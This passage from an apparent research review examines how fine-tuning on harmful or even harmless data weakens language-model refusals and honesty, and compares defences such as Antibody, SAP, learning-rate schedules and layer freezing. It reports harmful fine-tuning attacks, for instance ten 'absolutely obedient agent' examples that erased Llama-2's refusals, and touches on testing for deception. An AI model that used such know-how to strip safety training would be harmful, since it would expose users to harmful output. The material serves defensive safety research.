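Vaccine and VAA make safe answers robust. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, instead try to put the model in a flat region of the loss on harmful answers, so that harmful training examples have little to pull on. They define the sharpness of that loss as

L_harm(θ) − the lowest L_harm within a distance ρ of θ

SAM asks how much worse a loss can get nearby, while this measure asks how much a short move could improve it. If L_harm has slope s and curvature h along the move, a step of length ρ lowers it by about

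ρs − ½ρ²h

When ρ is small, the measure depends mainly on the slope. With ρ = 0.1 and s = 1, the measure is 0.1 when the curvature is zero and 0.05 when it is 10, so the more curved loss counts as flatter. Antibody therefore mainly reduces the gradient of harmful examples. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute its effect to small harmful gradients. Its success is weak evidence about sharpness defined as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

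Antibody has two other parts. During fine-tuning, it gives little weight to any example for which the model finds a standard refusal much more likely than the supplied answer. And during safety training, it teaches the model to refuse even after its weights have moved a short way in a harmful direction, which is closer to SAM on a safety loss. The team added the parts one at a time and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics with 20% harmful data:

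| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy on the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| With the flatness term | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| With weighting of examples as well | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| With refusals after a harmful move as well | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The flatness term accounted for a little under half of the total gain and also improved accuracy. Fine-tuning on purely harmless mathematics did little damage to safety even without Antibody, and the harmful score was 2.1% without it and 1.0% with it.

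Of these methods, Antibody has been tested most thoroughly across training settings. Its harmful score stayed below 10% from 10 to 100 epochs and rose markedly only when the learning rate reached 10⁻⁴, ten times the default. Booster, a later method from the group behind Vaccine, deteriorated much sooner. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Booster makes the same update as their flatness term in Antibody when that term's strength is constant. The weighting of examples is therefore more likely than flatness to explain why Antibody held up. But weighting requires control of the fine-tuning run, so it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

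### Steering the updates during fine-tuning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, act only during fine-tuning. At each step, their method SAP uses pairs of safe and harmful answers to find a small weight change Δ that would make the model more harmful. It then looks for a perturbation V of the activations in the middle layers that makes the following difference as large as possible:

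L_task(θ + Δ, V) − L_task(θ, V)

With V in place, moving towards harm should raise the loss on the new task, so the next training step should avoid that direction.

The two-step procedure resembles SAM. To first order, though, the difference is Δ·∇L_task, which measures whether the harmful direction and the new task's gradient agree, so SAP tries to remove a conflict between slopes rather than find a flat region. Wu and colleagues found such a conflict while training Llama-2 on Alpaca. In many layers and epochs, the direction that improved the task and the one that made the model more harmful had a cosine similarity above 0.3, whereas unrelated directions in so many dimensions would have a similarity of almost exactly zero. This supports the view that harmless data weaken refusals directly. It fits poorly with the steering theory, which assumes that the first updates barely change the weights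 that matter.

After harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 22.6% with SAP and 33.1% without it, and did the task equally well. The model had started at 30.9%, so SAP also made it safer than before, by training it on 50 pairs of answers. Mixing safety examples into the data, a much simpler remedy, gave 28.9%. SAP's score stayed between 20.4% and 25.5% at learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Each step took about 2.5 times as long. When the team later trained the protected models on harmful data, the advantage shrank to about five points after 100 steps.

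For seven-billion-weight Llama models, the four methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it perturbs | Loss it targets | Harmful score, harmless data | Harmful score, some harmful data | Task score, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Activations | Safe answers | 48.6 → 42.4% | 55.2 → 48.2% | 94.2 → 92.6% |
| VAA | Weights | Safe answers, by group | 23.1 → 12.4% | 32.9 → 20.0% | 91.8 → 90.6% |
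| Antibody | Weights | Harmful answers and refusals | 2.1 → 1.0% | 23.9 → 1.2% | 12.2 → 15.8% |
| SAP | Activations | New task | 33.1 → 22.6% | 43.8 → 28.2% | 0.514 → 0.521 |

Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with the method. The harmful share was 10% for Vaccine and VAA, 20% for Antibody and 15% for SAP. The task score is accuracy, except for SAP, where it is similarity to reference answers. The tasks and safety tests also differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are very informative.

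### Defences in other people's tests

Some of these gains disappeared when other teams repeated the tests. Nguyen and colleagues found that Vaccine had an average harmful score of 40.9% over four tasks, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues found that it helped on three tasks and hurt slightly on the fourth. Booster cut the average from 33.6% to 19.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests but left it almost unchanged in Chen and colleagues', at 34.8% compared with 34.5%.

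The two teams used different training settings, which may explain Booster's results. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while Chen and colleagues trained all the weights at 3 × 10⁻⁵. A defence that works only near the starting weights would probably fail when training moves them farther. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failures to task difficulty, because Booster failed on mathematics and open-ended instructions but still helped on SST2. Under either explanation, a result from one training setup is weak evidence that a defence will last under another.

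### Is flatness the reason?

These experiments show that training can make refusals more durable, but they give only limited support to the idea that sharpness causes refusals to be lost. The best support comes from VAA without its groups, which is close to plain SAM on a safety loss and lowered the harmful score by about six points. Even that result could have another explanation, because a model that has to refuse despite a perturbation may learn to refuse with a larger margin. Suppose two models begin with log-odds of refusal of 5 and 10, and fine-tuning lowers both by 6. Both refuse more than 99% of the time before fine-tuning, but afterwards the first refuses 27% of the time and the second 98%. The second model would also have had a lower Fisher sharpness at the start, so measuring sharpness before and after SAM wouldn't be enough to rule out the larger margin as the explanation.

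Vaccine offers some evidence against that alternative. Huang and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation and measured the safety loss at the beginning and end of fine-tuning. The loss rose from 0.0040 to 0.0437 with the weakest perturbation, but only from 0.0077 to 0.0089 with the strongest. The more robust model started with the higher loss, so greater confidence in its safe answers can't explain why its loss rose less. A flatter safety loss would produce this result, but so would a smaller change in the weights, which may be why accuracy on the new task fell from 94.4% to 89.0%.

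Vaccine cut the rise in safety loss by a factor of about 33, but it lowered the harmful score only from 54.4% to 44.2%. It protected the answers it was trained on far better than the model's responses to harmful requests it had not seen. If this holds for SAM in general, a developer could make the measured safety loss almost perfectly flat and the model could still lose many of its refusals of unseen harmful requests.

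## Can learning-rate schedules preserve refusals and honesty?

Methods derived from SAM add computation to every training step, and some also need safety data. Every fine-tuning run already has a learning-rate schedule, which sets the learning rate at each step, and changing it requires neither extra computation nor safety data. If step size and sharpness help explain why refusals weaken, a better schedule might prevent some of that weakening.

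A schedule has a peak, its highest learning rate, and a shape, the way the rate rises and falls around that peak. The usual shape starts with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero, and ends with a decay, often back to zero. Some schedules hold the rate constant in between. In the sweeps by Kim and colleagues and by Joshi and colleagues, a lower peak usually preserved more refusals. But no published study appears to have varied only the warmup or the decay and counted refusals.

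### One average rate, several shapes

Changing the shape of a schedule also changes how far the weights can move. A linear warmup followed by a linear or cosine decay to zero has an average rate of half its peak. A run that stays at the same peak throughout has twice the average rate, so any extra damage to refusals or honesty could come from the weights moving farther. A fair test of the schedule's shape would give both runs the same average rate.

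Even then, the runs would differ in two ways. Let g be the fine-tuning gradient and H the Hessian of a safety loss. At each step, curvature raises the safety loss by about ½η²gᵀHg. Because this grows with the square of η, the steps at high rates cost more than the steps at low rates save. Schedules also differ in how much of the movement comes early. If g and H stayed the same throughout, four schedules with the same average rate would compare as follows:

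| Schedule | Peak, relative to average | Damage from curvature, relative to constant rate | Share of movement in first tenth of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Linear decay to zero | 2 | 1.33 | 19% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 2 | 1.50 | 20% |
| Warmup over first tenth, then cosine decay | 2 | 1.48 | 10% |

The geometric views predict different results for these schedules. In the steering theory of Max Springer and colleagues, the weights follow a smooth path and the damage depends only on the sum of the learning rates, so all four schedules should do about the same harm. If the damage comes from curvature within each step, the constant rate should do the least harm in this simplified case. Real gradients are usually largest at the start, though, so high early rates do more damage and warmup should help. If catapults cause the damage, warmup should help a lot, but only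 in runs whose full rate exceeds the stability limit at the starting weights.

Decaying the learning rate η also raises the limit on the sharpness of the fine-tuning loss, so the model may become sharper and more fragile. This would mostly matter for the next round of fine-tuning, since the current one is almost over by then.

### Warmup and the first steps

The idea that a schedule can protect earlier learning is older than today's chat models. *StatLLaMA* (2026) credits ULMFiT, an early method for fine-tuning language models, with three remedies for forgetting: raising the learning rate quickly and then lowering it slowly, using different rates for different layers, and training the top layers first, then gradually adding the lower ones.

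In *A Better Start*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (a different Chen from those cited earlier) argue that without warmup, the first steps can push a model out of the safety basin. They illustrate this with RoBERTa, a small and older language model. At a peak rate of 10⁻⁴ with neither warmup nor decay, RoBERTa scored 50.5% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. Decay alone didn't change the score, but a schedule with warmup, a constant phase and decay raised it to 90.2%. On a task with three possible answers, RoBERTa scored 35.5% with neither, 31.8% with decay alone and 84.4% with the full schedule.

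So at high rates, warmup can determine whether fine-tuning works at all. But the team measured only how well models learned the new tasks. Their RoBERTa models label sentences and don't answer requests, so they have no refusal behavior for fine-tuning to remove.

The team also propose a new warmup based on how the loss responds to each change in the learning rate. When the response is erratic, their method scales up the loss to help the model escape narrow valleys near its starting point and reach wider ones farther away. This improved accuracy on the new tasks. A developer who wants to preserve a model's refusals may instead want it to stay near its starting point, because the wider valleys could lie outside the region where the model refuses.

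*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) offers better evidence that the first steps matter for refusals. It reports that the refusal direction in a model's internal states drifts fastest early in fine-tuning, so its method penalizes this drift most heavily at the start. This warmup applies to the penalty rather than the learning rate. A low early learning rate would also slow the early drift, but the same drift might happen later, once the rate had risen.

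### Small learning rates for specialized tasks

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a small peak learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general abilities when they trained models for specialized fields, and the models did about as well on the new task. For a better balance, they recommend their own method, TALR, which gives less weight to tokens the model assigns low probability. No method they tried eliminated the trade-off completely.

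Later results suggest this advice depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose three tasks barely covered in their models' pre-training: facts about 200 invented authors, university chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. For each task, they picked the largest rate that kept the average drop in general test scores below two points. The models forgot little at these rates but also learned less, especially about the invented authors. A model that has to memorize new facts may need larger changes to its weights than one that learns to apply what it already knows.

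### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues wanted to avoid this trade-off with a schedule they call FINCH. It lowers the learning rate when the loss on the new data is high and raises it as the loss falls:

η = min(η_base / √(L + ε), 5 × 10⁻⁵)

Here L is a running average of the loss on recent batches, ε is a small constant, and the developer chooses η_base by trial. With η_base = 10⁻⁵, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ at a loss of 4 and 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 1, and it reaches its cap at a loss of 0.04.

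The rule comes from an upper bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

The proof has two parts. The first approximates the change in the log-probability of any old answer by a slope term and a curvature term. An SGD step has length η‖g‖, so these terms are at most proportional to η‖g‖ and η²‖g‖². The second part shows that ‖g‖ is at most a constant times √L, because the gradient depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, and Pinsker's inequality bounds that difference in terms of the square root of the loss. Setting η in proportion to 1/√L therefore keeps the bound on the main term the same at every step.

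Curvature appears only in the second term, which is negligible at small learning rates. The argument for FINCH therefore relies on slopes, so FINCH's success would not show that sharpness causes forgetting.

The bound also explains less than it seems to. A high loss doesn't always mean a large gradient. A model that correctly gives each side of a fair coin a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 and an average gradient of zero, but FINCH would still slow its training. The proof covers only SGD, in which larger gradients lead to larger steps. The team trained with AdamW, which largely cancels the effect of gradient size, and they acknowledge this gap. Their bound on total forgetting grows with the number of steps, so it doesn't guarantee less forgetting from many small steps than from a few large ones.

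The experiments are stronger than the theory. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B and measured forgetting as the average change on four tests: common sense, sentence understanding, general knowledge and following instructions. In each cell, the first number is the score on the new task and the second is the average change on the old ones:

| Model and new task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Small learning rate | FINCH |
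|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, invented authors | 83.5, −9.6 | 65.8, −1.5 | 83.3, +0.1 |
| Llama, invented authors | 83.3, −9.0 | 69.5, −1.4 | 84.3, −1.2 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 62.5, −10.9 | 56.7, +0.6 | 65.0, −1.6 |
| Llama, chemistry | 55.8, −9.6 | 51.7, −0.1 | 56.7, +1.7 |
| Qwen, Galician | 89.0, −14.3 | 77.5, −0.7 | 90.0, −2.4 |
| Llama, Galician | 97.0, −8.5 | 94.0, −1.8 | 98.5, −0.5 |

FINCH reduced total forgetting across the six rows by 93% while still learning the new tasks. The small learning rate reduced forgetting by 92%, but its scores on the new tasks were 3 to 18 points lower than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

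The comparison probably overstates the benefit, though. The team chose the ordinary runs only by their score on the new task, and Joshi and colleagues showed that this can select a run that forgets far more for a negligible gain. A learning rate between the two extremes might have kept most of the new-task gain and most of the earlier training. It is also unclear whether FINCH works because it responds to the loss. Its learning rate starts low and rises as training succeeds, much like a long warmup with no decay, while the other runs warmed up over 5% of the steps and then followed a cosine decay. The published comparisons don't include a fixed schedule that rises in the same way. If such a schedule did equally well, the benefit would come from the low early rate.

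Another of their tests counts against sudden jumps as the cause of forgetting. They clipped the gradient, which shortens it whenever it exceeds a set length. Lowering that limit from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average loss on old tasks only from 9.6 to 8.3 points for Qwen and from 9.0 to 8.5 for Llama. If a few oversized gradients caused most of the forgetting, clipping should have helped more. Kim and colleagues had found a larger benefit for refusals, so clipping may protect refusals better than it protects old tasks.

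Prashant and colleagues measured neither sharpness nor refusals. A refusal test would have been informative because their Galician data is a translation of Alpaca, and fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs by Cao and colleagues.

### Forgetting in 150 steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, show that a model can quickly lose a skill even at a low learning rate. They pre-trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, at an initial learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Within the first 150 of 62,500 steps, its accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

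When the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. The model had kept its knowledge but lost the ability to use it, which they call "spurious forgetting". They report that the effect also appears with other optimizers and learning rates.

In the first 150 steps, the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions. A warmup over 3% of this run would last 1,875 steps and slow the collapse, but it would not prevent the conflict if the two tasks are opposed from the start.

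Refusals behaved similarly. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples in which the model presents itself as an absolutely obedient agent. The examples contain no harmful requests, but afterwards the model answered almost every request in AdvBench. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. This agrees with the quick recovery that Guo and colleagues found after training on Alpaca.

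Freezing the lowest layers, which amounts to setting their learning rate to zero, was the most effective of the remedies that need no stored old data. Freezing three layers lowered the attack success rate after the obedience training from 99.8% to 79.6%, and freezing six lowered it to 1.2%. The researchers don't present freezing as a defence against attacks. Their figures don't show whether the model with six frozen layers still learned to be obedient, and learning this would have made refusals harder to preserve.

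It isn't obvious why freezing works so well. The researchers prove, for a simplified network, that the limit on how much the output can change grows with the number of layers that change. Freezing six of Llama-2's 32 layers would reduce that limit by only about a fifth. Guo and colleagues also traced weakened refusals to the last layers, not the first. The two findings are compatible if small changes in the early layers grow as they pass through the network, but nobody has checked this in the same model.

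Freezing layers hurts performance when the new task requires new facts. In a test that taught Llama-3-8B corrected facts, freezing six layers reduced the share of facts the model learned and kept from 62.5% to 51.5%. On a sequence of eight other tasks, freezing raised the average score from 47.4 to 51.9.

The experiment with invented people also tested elastic weight consolidation, a method based on curvature that penalizes changes to weights with high Fisher information. It raised accuracy on the old questions from 11.2% to only 13.5%, compared with 44.2% for the best version of freezing and 76.9% for mixing in a fifth of the old data. The Fisher matrix did not show the lower layers to be important. This result concerns question answering, but defences that use Fisher information to find the weights behind refusals could have the same problem.

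### The schedule of safety training itself

Developers also choose a learning-rate schedule for safety training. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses LoRA at a rate of 10⁻⁴ with a warmup over the first 3% of steps. If a decaying rate leaves a model in a sharper region, ending safety training at a very low rate could make refusals more fragile. This is only an inference from pre-training, where Yano and colleagues found that models trained without decay did better after fine-tuning. No published study appears to have tested it for safety training.

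The inference may not hold, because safety training is short and sharpness has little time to rise. Guo and colleagues found that further safety training made refusals much less sharp, although their measure falls automatically as refusals become more likely. Decay also lowers the loss markedly, and *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* describes the reasons as still poorly understood. In safety training, a lower loss would mean more confident refusals, which can survive more damage.

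Suppose a model trained with learning-rate decay starts with log-odds of refusal of 8, and these fall by 10 for each unit that later fine-tuning moves the weights. Without decay, the log-odds start at 6 and fall by 6 per unit. After a quarter of a unit, the model trained with decay refuses 99.6% of the time and the other model 98.9%. They refuse equally often after half a unit, but after a full unit the model trained with decay refuses 12% of the time and the other 50%. The better schedule would depend on how much fine-tuning the developer expects.

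To test this, a developer could give two copies of a model safety training that differs only in whether the learning rate decays, then fine-tune both on Alpaca and count refusals at several points. Outsiders can't easily learn the answer from released models. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* notes that Qwen2 started out less safe than Llama 2 and Llama 3 and was less robust to fine-tuning. It suggests that Qwen2 had less thorough safety training, but companies don't disclose the details needed to verify this.

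### Three kinds of honesty

Safety training also teaches models to answer honestly, which involves at least three behaviors: giving correct answers instead of repeating popular errors, admitting ignorance, and not deceiving, meaning never trying to make someone believe something the model represents internally as false. Fine-tuning could damage any one of these and leave the others intact.

Most of the evidence concerns truthful answers and comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kim and colleagues used it to measure usefulness rather than safety. Joshi and colleagues grouped it with multiple-choice and similar tests, where high learning rates lowered scores much less than on tests with written answers, including tests of refusals.

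TruthfulQA scores were less stable than those of that group as a whole. The table shows the runs with the best combined result on new and old tasks. The last column gives the TruthfulQA score after self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers and learns from a slowly changing copy of itself that has access to the correct answers.

| Model and new task | General knowledge (MMLU) | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA with self-distillation |
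|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | 71.8 → 71.5 | 47.9 → 45.4 | 46.7 |
| 7B, tool use | 71.8 → 71.5 | 47.9 → 42.1 | 47.0 |
| 7B, bar exam | 71.8 → 71.6 | 47.9 → 39.3 | 45.4 |
| 14B, chemistry | 78.9 → 77.8 | 51.8 → 48.3 | 49.8 |
| 14B, tool use | 78.9 → 78.3 | 51.8 → 48.1 | 49.4 |
| 14B, bar exam | 78.9 → 78.7 | 51.8 → 43.0 | 48.9 |

General knowledge hardly changed, while TruthfulQA scores fell by 2 to 9 points. On the tool-use task, the score fell to 36.1 in the aggressive run, which used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but was 45.7 in the gentle run. The learning rate therefore matters for truthful answers too.

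Refusals and truthful answers also respond differently to the same method, so a developer can't substitute a test of one for a test of the other. Self-distillation preserved TruthfulQA scores better than ordinary fine-tuning in all six cases, but it preserved jailbreak resistance worse in four. For the 7-billion-weight model trained on chemistry, both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, yet the jailbreak score was 13.4 with self-distillation and 18.0 with ordinary fine-tuning.

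### Why a stable multiple-choice score is not enough

Testers usually score a multiple-choice test of this kind by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common set-up in which TruthfulQA uses these probabilities, while a test of instruction-following uses answers the model writes.

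Suppose a model gives a truthful answer 60% of the time and repeats a common misconception 20% of the time. After fine-tuning, those rates fall to 6% and 2%, and in nearly all other cases the model makes up a fluent answer. The multiple-choice score doesn't change, because the truthful answer is still three times as likely as the misconception, but a user who talks to the model would notice a very large difference.

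The test also doesn't measure the other two kinds of honesty. It doesn't show whether a model would admit that it didn't know, because picking the most likely option always produces an answer. It can't reveal deception either, since a model that recognizes the truth but tells users something else could get a perfect score. A falling score is ambiguous, because the model may have lost knowledge rather than truthfulness.

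Prashant and colleagues went somewhat further. Besides TruthfulQA, they used HaluEval, which asks a model to tell a correct answer from an invented one. They also asked Qwen how confident it was in its TruthfulQA answers, from 0 to 100, and calculated the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated confidence − 1 if correct, or 0 if wrong)²

with confidence as a fraction. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81, and one given with 50% confidence adds 0.25, so lower scores are better. The changes after ordinary fine-tuning and with FINCH, in points, were:

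| New task | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | −13.9 and −2.6 | −9.8 and +3.3 | +14.7 and +9.1 |
| Chemistry | −5.9 and +0.2 | −15.3 and −0.6 | +1.4 and +2.6 |
| Galician | −7.8 and −4.0 | −18.8 and +6.7 | +6.2 and +3.3 |

(The three Galician figures for ordinary fine-tuning are identical to those the paper gives for another method, so one set may be a copying error.)

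FINCH preserved the ability to recognize true answers much better than ordinary fine-tuning did. It did less to keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy, which is the measure closest to admitting ignorance. The Brier score gets worse when a model makes more mistakes, even if its stated confidence doesn't change. If a model always claims 80% confidence, each extra percentage point of error adds 0.6 points to the score. At that rate, ordinary fine-tuning's 13.9-point drop on TruthfulQA would account for about 8 of the 14.7 points it added to the Brier score, and FINCH's 2.6-point drop would account for less than 2 of the 9.1 points it added. The remaining 6 to 8 points in each case would come from confidence that matched accuracy less well. Constant confidence is a crude assumption, but the estimate suggests that a better schedule can protect a model's answers while its confidence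 still becomes less reliable.

LoRA may also protect one kind of behaviour and not another. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it preserved refusals better than any other method. In tests by Prashant and colleagues, training with LoRA on the invented authors lowered the TruthfulQA score by 16.4 points, more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The models, data and learning rates differed, so these results are only a reason to test both refusals and honesty.

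Training on unfamiliar facts may especially discourage a model from admitting ignorance, because every example shows it a confident answer to a question it couldn't have answered before. Prashant and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on new knowledge makes models hallucinate more. After the training on invented authors, Qwen's answers on the instruction-following test shrank from about 1,700 characters to 570. Shorter answers leave less room for caveats, but the team didn't check whether caveats disappeared.

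Neither Joshi et al. nor Prashant et al. tested for deception. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* comes closer. It found that stopping training early preserved the model's alignment, and misaligned answers can include deceptive ones. But it measured misalignment in general, so it doesn't show how deception in particular depends on training settings.

### Choosing settings by what they preserve

Developers can choose better settings without knowing why refusals weaken. Joshi and colleagues recommend judging each run by its gain on the new task plus its average change on old ones, or picking the run with the largest gain among those that stay within a limit on forgetting. For chemistry, choosing by the new task alone gained 2.2 more points on that task but lost 7.1 more points on the old ones.

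Tuning the learning rate and batch size need not take many runs. Joshi and colleagues describe a search that starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. If the model's old abilities fall by more than two points, the developer tries lower rates, and otherwise higher ones. The search took four runs instead of 21. It found the same settings as the full search for two of the three tasks and came within 2.7 points for the third. They also found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts, could replace all nine when comparing runs.

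Both shortcuts are designed to preserve an average, which is a weakness for safety. The best combined run on the bar exam, for example, halved the 7-billion-weight model's resistance to jailbreaks. It would be safer to set a separate limit for each behaviour that must be preserved, then choose the run with the largest gain among those that meet every limit.

Such a validation set should include plainly harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless requests that look suspicious, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. For honesty, the model should write its own answers. The set could contain questions that invite common misconceptions, questions nobody could answer, and similar questions with known answers, to catch models that claim ignorance too often. Tests for deception are harder to design. One option is to give the model a fact in its instructions, along with a reason to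 hide it, and compare its answers before and after fine-tuning.

The set also has to be large enough. With 300 harmful prompts and a refusal rate of 77%, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a limit of two points would often reject good runs and accept bad ones. With 1,400 prompts, the error is about 1.1 points. Because the best of many runs may have scored well partly by luck, the developer should test the chosen model again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.
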